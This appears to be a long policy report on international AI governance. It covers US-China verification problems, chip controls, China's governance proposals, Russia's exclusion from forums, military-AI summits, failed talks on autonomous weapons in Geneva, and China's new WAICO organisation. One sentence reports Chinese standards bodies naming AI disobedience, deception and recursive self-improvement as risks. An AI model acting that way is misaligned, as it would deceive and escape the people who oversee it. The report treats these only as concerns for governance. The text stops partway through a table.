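Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss said she doubted that China would keep its word. Beijing has similar doubts about the United States, which has changed its chip rules repeatedly. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of going back on an understanding between the two leaders. Because the bargain over chips and minerals was unwritten, outsiders cannot tell which government broke it first. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

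Arms control suggests that rivals can cooperate without trust if they can check each other's compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes on development. Braking makes sense for one country only if it has good reason to believe the other is braking too, so the proposal needs reliable verification.

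*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what verification would involve for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared project was what its owner claimed, and that nobody was running an undeclared project in a known or hidden data centre.

The study describes six independent ways to detect violations, three of which use equipment. Security features inside chips could record what the chips do, devices on the cables could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could check whether electricity use matches the declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Any one of the six could in theory be enough, so a violator would have to evade them all.

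None of the six methods is dependable yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that use people are available sooner, but they depend on whether employees are willing to report their own government or company, and on how well those employees can lie. Relying on employees to come forward could be a serious weakness in China, where a whistleblower would have little protection from the state.

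Experts are more confident about inspecting buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections as "currently deployable" and traces the model to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material. The paper also warns that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

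A recent criminal case shows what inspectors would face. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recounts that the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. An inspector who only counted boxes would not have noticed that the real servers were gone. A government could do much more than three people, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars evading checks.

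Very large data centres are hard to hide, which helps inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that large clusters would probably be known and monitored under an agreement, but that violators might use small secret ones. Verification is therefore more promising for a limit on the largest training runs than for a ban on particular kinds of research.

However, the lack of verification was no reason to leave China out of the Bletchley Declaration or the G7 code, because neither contains limits that an inspector could check. It does cast serious doubt on whether a more ambitious agreement could work soon.

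### Values, censorship and China's own rules

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in several respects. It has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021, which require companies to give users information about how they select content. Providers also file certain algorithms with the state. China later added rules on synthetic media and generative AI services. Its standards body, TC260, has published safety requirements that call for tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Another national standard describes tests against attackers ranging from ordinary users to people with full control of a model's internals.

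The same system enforces censorship. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that the authorities consider a threat to state power. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that these controls are embedded in Chinese models and spread as other countries adopt those models. Wang also criticises China's proposals for global governance for emphasising sovereignty and cooperation between states without making commitments on rights.

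Even a technical agreement can be difficult because China and the United States may use "safety" to mean different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. It found that an evaluation by a Chinese state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography. American officials, by contrast, asked whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon than an internet search does. A joint safety test that followed the Chinese approach could end up checking whether a model's output complies with censorship rules.

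Yet Siddiqui and colleagues also found more agreement than the political argument suggests.

| Overlap between the documents | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, models that nobody can explain | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
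| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability |

The results have limits. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since rescinded. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies rather than the state. Broad agreement that AI should be reliable also leaves open who tests it and what counts as a failure.

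Official views in China seem to have moved closer to Western concerns about frontier AI since then. In 2024 TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard, then deleted the reference from a later draft. It has since warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development, and identified disobedience and deception as risks, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Trump administration has become wary of the word "safety". JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

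Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the two countries can work on their common concerns despite their differences, whereas Wang's analysis implies that such work could lend respectability to a repressive model. Both have a point, and how far each applies depends on the subject. Governments can discuss how to stop an AI model from copying itself without endorsing Chinese censorship, but they could hardly write joint rules on disinformation. Differences over values have not always kept countries out, since the Global Partnership on AI admitted Saudi Arabia.

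### The political cost of talking to Beijing

American politicians gain little from defending talks with China. Voters may never hear about an accident that a safety agreement prevents, but opponents can attack a meeting the same day. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, members of both parties criticised the welcome he received. According to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), lawmakers had long found "little downside" to a hawkish tone. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi, whom he called a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator".

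Both parties also want to preserve the American lead in AI, as a congressional hearing in June 2026 showed (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). That goal makes domestic regulation harder too. Baker and colleagues note that lobbyists in Washington have argued against strict safety rules by saying they would give China the advantage, and that China's government has retreated from its own stricter proposals amid similar fears of falling behind. Each country's wariness of the other thus weakens the rules it might have brought to an international forum.

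Congress does not appear to be uniformly opposed to talks. During the same visit, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI, with "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. At a press conference that day, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and colleagues including Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned against weakening the chip controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

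Democrats were asking Trump to be firmer on chips and more ambitious on safety. An American president can probably withstand the political damage from discussing AI accidents with China, but trading chips for a safety agreement would do much more damage. China wants chips most, so this limits what an American negotiator can offer.

Rishi Sunak went ahead with the Bletchley invitation despite the revolt in his own party, so the political damage was bearable in Britain too. Britain was also constrained by its closeness to Washington. Chatham House pointed out in 2023 that the heads of the British and American security services had issued an unprecedented joint warning about China in 2022, and that Britain was under pressure to follow the American approach. This pressure may have made full inclusion harder for Britain than a limited invitation.

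### What China objects to

China's official objections concern who makes the rules, and only partly what the rules contain.

China's most frequent demand is that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for AI governance. Its envoy in Vienna repeated this position in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. A UN forum would give every developing country a seat, and China expects many of them to share its views on development, so the demand suits its interests as well as its stated principles.

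Sovereignty is a second concern. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This definition appeals to governments that want to buy both American and Chinese technology, and it is useful to China, which sells such technology. In its 2023 initiative, China also asked AI suppliers to respect the laws of the countries where they operate. Chinese law requires censorship, so a foreign company that followed this principle in China would have to censor its products there.

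China's initiative also presents developing and using AI as an equal right of all countries, whatever their size or social system, and Jia centred his speech on help for poorer countries. Many governments without advanced AI industries would agree with this principle. But it also supports China's case against the chip controls, since a country can't exercise a right to develop AI if it can't buy the equipment.

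Finally, China opposes blocs. In 2023 a Chinese official accused "a certain developed country" of seeking to build "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological dominance. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets this as a complaint about American chip controls, which suggests that China saw the clubs and the controls as parts of one policy. American supporters of the Global Partnership on AI had presented it as a check on China, which made that view more plausible.

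Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take these principles. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* calls Xi's complaints about national security "brazen", because China itself restricts data, finance and rare earths on security grounds. It describes the initiative as an attempt to export Chinese norms that ignore human rights. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, reads the official texts more hopefully and points to China's renewed call in July 2025 for a "widely recognized safety governance framework".

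China has been more flexible in practice than in principle. It signed declarations at non-UN summits in Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China’s Approach to AI Development and Governance* describes Chinese engagement at three levels: international organisations such as the UN and BRICS, the summits and the G20, and talks with individual countries. BRICS is also a club, and Xi proposed an AI study group there in August 2023. China therefore seems to object most strongly to clubs in which it has no say.

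### What a different forum could change

A host could remove several of these obstacles. It could let China help write the first draft, which the G7 did not do with the Hiroshima code. It could limit the text to dangerous capabilities and leave out democracy, as at Bletchley, or ask the UN to convene the meeting. Allies could keep sensitive tests among themselves while China joined work on defining incidents and verification methods. Each change has drawbacks. Wang would object to a text without rights, and a UN negotiation could take years and produce a weaker agreement.

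Verification is difficult partly for technical reasons and partly because the governments are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests while they were still enemies, and a forum could sponsor similar research on AI. Joint development would give each side more reason to trust the equipment, but it would not make either government willing to open its most sensitive data centres.

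The chip controls, the fear of military advantage and most of the political risk in Washington come from the rivalry between the United States and China. Better membership rules would not persuade the United States to give up its lead or China to accept permanent second place. After the Shenzhen meeting, a consultant who had attended the related business summit told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that progress was relatively easy on farm trade compared with AI and chip controls.

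Baker and colleagues suggest that both problems might ease if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips. It could then forbid dangerous uses and allow more sales, instead of restricting whole countries. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn what Chinese developers did with it. But the equipment for such checks is still easy to circumvent, and few American politicians would currently risk proposing such a deal.

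## Why was Russia left out, and what does that mean for talks on military AI?

Western governments left Russia out mainly because of its war against Ukraine. They also distrust China, but they had a reason to invite it because it builds some of the world's most capable AI models. Russia builds no comparable models, so its absence did little harm to talks on civilian AI. Its absence matters more for talks on military AI, because Russia is fighting a war with AI-assisted weapons, has more nuclear warheads than any other country, and can block any decision in the main UN forum on autonomous weapons.

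### How Russia lost its seats

China never belonged to the Western groups that began writing AI rules, but Russia had belonged to two of them, the G8 and the Council of Europe, and had been negotiating to join a third, the OECD. The other seven G8 leaders suspended Russia in March 2014 for annexing Crimea. If they had not, Russia might have taken part when the group started the Hiroshima Process in 2023.

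The OECD had been discussing membership with Russia since 2007. It postponed the talks in March 2014 and ended them on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia three weeks later, shortly before a Council committee began drafting an AI convention. By July 2023, when the White House published its list of 20 consulted countries, Russia had lost its place in most of the bodies that the United States and its allies used for AI policy.

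Sanctions widened the gap. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States restricted exports of chips, computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia, and the EU, Britain and Japan adopted similar measures. These controls came more than seven months before the main American chip controls on China and covered a much wider range of ordinary electronics. In April 2022 the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that is one of Russia's two leading AI developers. This would have made it awkward at best for a Western host to invite Sberbank to a safety summit, though it could invite Alibaba fairly easily.

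Russia's absence from Bletchley Park seems to have caused hardly any argument in Britain, unlike China's invitation. Rishi Sunak wanted the leading AI powers there, and Russia was not one of them.

The organisers of the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023, invited China but not Russia. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that they left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. Since they invited China, they cannot have excluded Russia simply for being authoritarian.

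Russia has never been completely isolated. It kept its seat in the G20, attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and joined WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai that July. Its participation can still cause trouble, as when Ukraine abstained in a UN vote on a scientific panel because one of the experts was Russian.

### Russia's position and its civilian AI industry

Russia's main official document on AI is a national strategy that Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019 and revised in February 2024. Like Western texts, it includes human rights, safety and transparency among its principles, but it adds "technological sovereignty", meaning that Russia should rely mainly on its own AI. In the 2024 revision, the government complained that "unfriendly states" were limiting Russia's access to the technology. Putin had told a Moscow conference in November 2023 that Western dominance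 in AI was unacceptable and that some Western models were biased against Russian culture.

Russia wants the UN to lead international AI governance, and in July 2025 it joined the other BRICS countries in a statement saying so. China's position is similar. At home, Russia has relied largely on a voluntary ethics code that Sberbank, Yandex and other companies signed in 2021. On weapons, it told the UN in 2024 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions.

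Russia's civilian computing capacity is modest. According to the revised strategy, its supercomputers had a combined capacity of 0.073 exaflops in 2022 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), and the government hopes to reach one exaflop by 2030. A single American machine, El Capitan, has exceeded 1.7 exaflops since 2024. These figures leave out many commercial data centres, but the gap is too wide for their omission to matter much.

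Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's models are widely used in Russia but do not match the best American or Chinese systems. Yandex built one of its leading models of 2025, YandexGPT 5 Pro, on weights Alibaba had released. An agreement on training frontier AI could therefore work for some time without Russia if it covered the United States and China.

AI weapons can need far less computing power than frontier models. A drone can recognise a vehicle and steer towards it using a small onboard computer. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that selected targets with the help of a commercial Nvidia module. Sanctions that keep Russia from training a frontier model may do little to stop it from fitting thousands of drones with older chips. In February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, named both Russia and China as countries "moving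 very fast" on military AI.

### The REAIM summits

The Hague meeting was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series to discuss all military uses of AI, including logistics, intelligence and planning, whereas earlier UN talks had focused on autonomous weapons. All three outcome documents are voluntary.

| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China | India | Russia |
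|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Over 90 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35, later 45 | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse | Absent |

The Hague's Call to Action had two modest goals, to continue an international dialogue and to share knowledge and good practice. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 endorsers, while Sterling reported more than 60. By either count, they included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. China's representative, Jian Tan, warned against seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and asked countries to work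 through the UN. Israel took part but did not sign, and Ukraine did not attend.

In Seoul, governments moved from general concern to a 20-point Blueprint for Action. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists compliance with international law, human accountability, reliable systems and appropriate human involvement among the principles. The organisers again left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). India and Israel attended but did not sign, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

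China attended the Seoul summit but rejected the text. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, it objected mainly to language on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia was left out of the summit, so it never had the chance to refuse.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Some delegates told her that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant, and a UN researcher advising the process said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The declaration, published by REAIM (2026), covers the benefits of military AI, such as keeping personnel out of danger and protecting civilians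 better, before the risks. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

Ten more countries seem to have joined since. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on the list.

The drop in support had much more to do with a change in US policy than with Russia, which had been absent all along. The Biden administration had helped drive the first two summits, but the Trump administration did not want to help write international norms. In January 2026, the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepted no limits on the use of AI beyond those set by law.

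### The American Political Declaration

The United States used the Hague summit to launch its own document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which was more specific than the Call to Action. Endorsing states would review whether new systems complied with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and build in safeguards. They also agreed that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

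The first version had 12 guidelines, including human control over nuclear weapons use. The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 had ten measures and omitted the nuclear commitment. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined that month. The number was 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and close to 60 in October, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

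Russia, China and India were not among these countries. An American official, Bonnie Jenkins, had said in The Hague that the United States was "open to engagement with any country" interested in joining. So Russia was not formally barred from joining, although it had been barred from the summit. But it was very unlikely to endorse an American text while Ukraine was using American weapons against its army.

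DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that Russia and China may have objected more to the guardrails coming from the US than to their content. It also noted that Israel and Ukraine were missing from the November 2023 list, probably because both were using AI in wars at the time. The same reason could apply to Russia, since a government at war does not want to explain its targeting methods. But being at war can't be the decisive reason, because Ukraine endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña documents while at war.

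The declaration's endorsers set up three working groups, which might have developed common methods for testing and legal review had they continued. Just Security reports that their work stopped in 2025 after the change of US administration. The process failed because the United States, which had founded it, lost interest, and Russia's absence played no visible part.

### Votes in the General Assembly

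Russia cannot be left out of the UN, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person directing each attack. The UN has dealt with them in two forums. The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, can produce binding law, but any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

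In the Assembly, Russia has been in a small minority on every resolution about autonomous weapons.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

In 2023, India, Belarus and Mali joined Russia in voting against the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. India argued that the resolution would create a second process alongside the CCW, and it considered a binding treaty premature. Neither India nor China voted against the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Support has stayed at about the same level since 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest figure.

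These large majorities can be misleading because the resolutions required very little. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The next two provided for two days of consultations in New York and urged the CCW's expert group to finish its work. Fewer countries, around 100, want binding rules.

The Assembly has also voted on military AI more broadly. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution that grew out of the REAIM summits. A year later, the United States opposed its successor, arguing that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Neither Russia nor any other nuclear-armed state supported a Mexican resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons.

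### How Russia blocked a treaty mandate in Geneva

The CCW's expert group agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but made little progress towards a treaty. Its mandate was due to end in 2026, so the parties had to decide at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November what should follow.

Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, sets out states' positions beforehand. An Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Britain did not back the Irish proposal either.

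Russia obstructed the conference from its first session. It blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia repeatedly took the floor on the last scheduled day with objections and small amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the Swiss chair as the deadline approached.

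The most detailed account of the final night comes from Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and is no neutral observer. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text became weaker in stages:

1. The majority began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
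3. During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have been a convenient way to avoid bargaining. Either way, Russia could block negotiations because the other 127 parties could not outvote it.

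Observers disagreed about how bad the outcome was. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) called it a collapse. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* described a pledge to develop new rules within two years and quoted a diplomat who said a protocol "remains a possibility". The pessimists have the better case because the parties can adopt a binding text only by consensus, so the governments that weakened the mandate can also weaken or block any text that the talks produce.

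Russia was only partly to blame. Løvold holds the United States equally responsible for weakening the text during the week, although the last reported objections were Russian. Even without Russia in the CCW, the conference would have needed American and Israeli consent. Russia's behaviour may have spared the United States from having to cast the final veto itself.

### What the United States and China agreed without Russia

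The United States and China have reached bilateral understandings on military AI. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither side accepted inspections. The leaders did not define "human control", so the term might cover a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds.

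Xi accepted this only two months after China refused the Seoul blueprint over similar language. The setting had changed more obviously than the substance, so China may have been more willing to make the statement directly to the United States, as an equal, than in a document that other governments had written.

Britain, France and the United States had made a comparable commitment in 2022. After Lima, Russia appears to have been the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not made one. This matters because Russia has about 5,500 warheads, while China had about 600 at the start of 2025. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. People reportedly remain part of its chain of command, but Russia has not formally assured other governments that this will continue.

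The second understanding is broader but vaguer. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

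These are different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing its target, while the other two might apply only to a decision to start a campaign. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not describe them. The United States was resisting binding rules in Geneva that same week, which suggests that it meant the narrower version, or at least wanted to stay free to interpret the promise.

Russia is not a party to either understanding. Both could still influence Russia, because it would find it harder to reject a standard that Beijing supports than one from Washington. But neither gives the United States or China any right to ask how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces or on the battlefield.

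### Can rules on military AI wait for Russia?

The case for leaving Russia until later is partly practical. An invitation in 2023 or 2024 would have rewarded Russia while it was invading Ukraine, and might have driven away Ukraine and its closest supporters. Russia might also have used its seat as it did in Geneva. Brekelmans accepted at the Seoul summit that "we will never have the whole world on board", and wanted principles partly so that governments could confront countries that break them.

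Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should continue REAIM whether or not the United States and China take part. Armies are already adopting AI, often with few policies or none, and need advice on using it safely. Middle powers could teach one another how to test systems and train operators without waiting for a global consensus. This reasoning applies even more easily to Russia, because REAIM has worked without it from the start.

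The counterargument is that countries may be unwilling to follow rules their enemies ignore. In A Coruña, Brekelmans described this as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remain free. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that the danger is real. Russia never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, but the ban failed along the border where a war with Russia seemed most likely.

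Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of rules. A country that tests its targeting software properly is less likely to hit its own troops or a hospital, whatever Russia does. Legal reviews, training and clear chains of command are worth having for similar reasons. Most of the REAIM principles are like this, so governments lose little by adopting them without Russia.

A ban on weapons that choose their own targets is much harder to sustain when opponents haven't joined it. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and an autonomous drone can continue without one. An army that gave up this ability against an opponent that kept it could lose battles. Poland and the Baltic states are unlikely to accept that risk, so a ban without Russia would probably attract mainly countries that do not expect to fight it. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under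 human control falls in between. Each nuclear power has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch, but Russia's rivals would be safer if Russia made the same promise.

Russia can block a treaty on autonomous weapons in the CCW, and Løvold wants the treaty's supporters to leave that forum. Just Security had predicted in February that a weak mandate would bring loud calls to negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent. Russia could ignore such a treaty, since it would bind only the countries that joined it. The treaty could still make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell, as the mine ban did for mines, but it would not limit Russia's use of the drones it already flies over Ukraine.

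## What forums did China and the United Nations set up for the states left out?

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and 37 states have signed its founding treaty. The United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. All three deal only with civilian AI, and so far none has produced a rule that developers must follow.

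### China's path to its own organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Most of the governments represented there had not been on the White House list that July. The Initiative contains China's complaints about technology barriers and its call for a UN institution. It also contains some proposals that Western safety officials could have made, such as that developers should test systems according to their level of risk and that AI should always remain under human control.

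SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two other principles in the Initiative: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a public good that should narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. China followed it with a capacity-building plan that September. The resolution created no fund or body, but it gave China a record of leading on a subject that the G7's code of conduct had hardly touched.

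On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" and supports the UN's panel and dialogue, which governments were still negotiating. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI action plan instructing American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

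At first, China's proposal prioritised rule-making. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in South Korea that November, and China repeated it in June 2026 during the G7 summit in Evian. On 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai.

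### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement aims to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the AI divide, and deal with the risks of AI together. The word "non-discriminatory" is presumably aimed at the American chip controls. The summary of the main provisions below draws on an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean.

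| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all states, with no stated criteria, though the Council approves applications |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Organs | A Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Chair | The Council elects one, with regard to "equitable geographical distribution" |
| Decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting; two-thirds of all members must attend |
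| Money | Annual contributions, donations, and revenue from projects |
| Entry into force | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice, and debts remain payable |

The functions in Article 3 are mostly practical. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and bring its work closer to the UN's. According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are building capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Safety appears in the aims but not among these priorities, and the guidelines Ma described a year earlier are also less prominent.

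None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect developers, set limits on dangerous capabilities or investigate accidents. A legal article on Völkerrechtsblog had argued for a much stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Magliveras thinks the organisation could still adopt binding principles without a further treaty. That may be legally possible, but its functions concern aligning and coordinating national rules, and governments that joined for the training courses may not want binding principles.

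The voting rule gives China no formal veto. If all 29 founders ratified, 20 would have to attend a meeting, and 14 of those 20 could carry a decision over China's objection once every effort to reach consensus had failed. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but that is just under two-thirds of 20. If all 37 signatories were members, 25 would have to attend and 17 votes could be enough. It would still be bold for most of the others to outvote the country that hosts the organisation and will probably pay for much of it.

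The low threshold for entry into force is another problem, because WAICO could start work with only three members and hold a meeting with two. Magliveras warns that a single vote might then decide a matter, though this could happen only if the other member present abstained. His wider concern is sound, because a very small group could elect the chair and adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had a vote.

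Annual contributions will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, which include a special class for the poorest countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. This should be easier for poor countries to afford than the flat EUR 20,000 that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) charges, but the difference won't be known until the Council sets a budget.

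WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. Even so, a Chinese AI developer could in principle help finance a body that finds buyers for AI products. How serious that conflict of interest becomes will depend on financial regulations that the Council has not yet written.

### The 29 founders and the eight later signatories

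Only two of the 20 countries that the White House consulted in July 2023 have signed the WAICO agreement. The table divides SESEC's full list of signatories by whether the White House consulted them.

| | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted in July 2023 | Brazil, Kenya | None |
| In the G20 but not consulted | China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | None |
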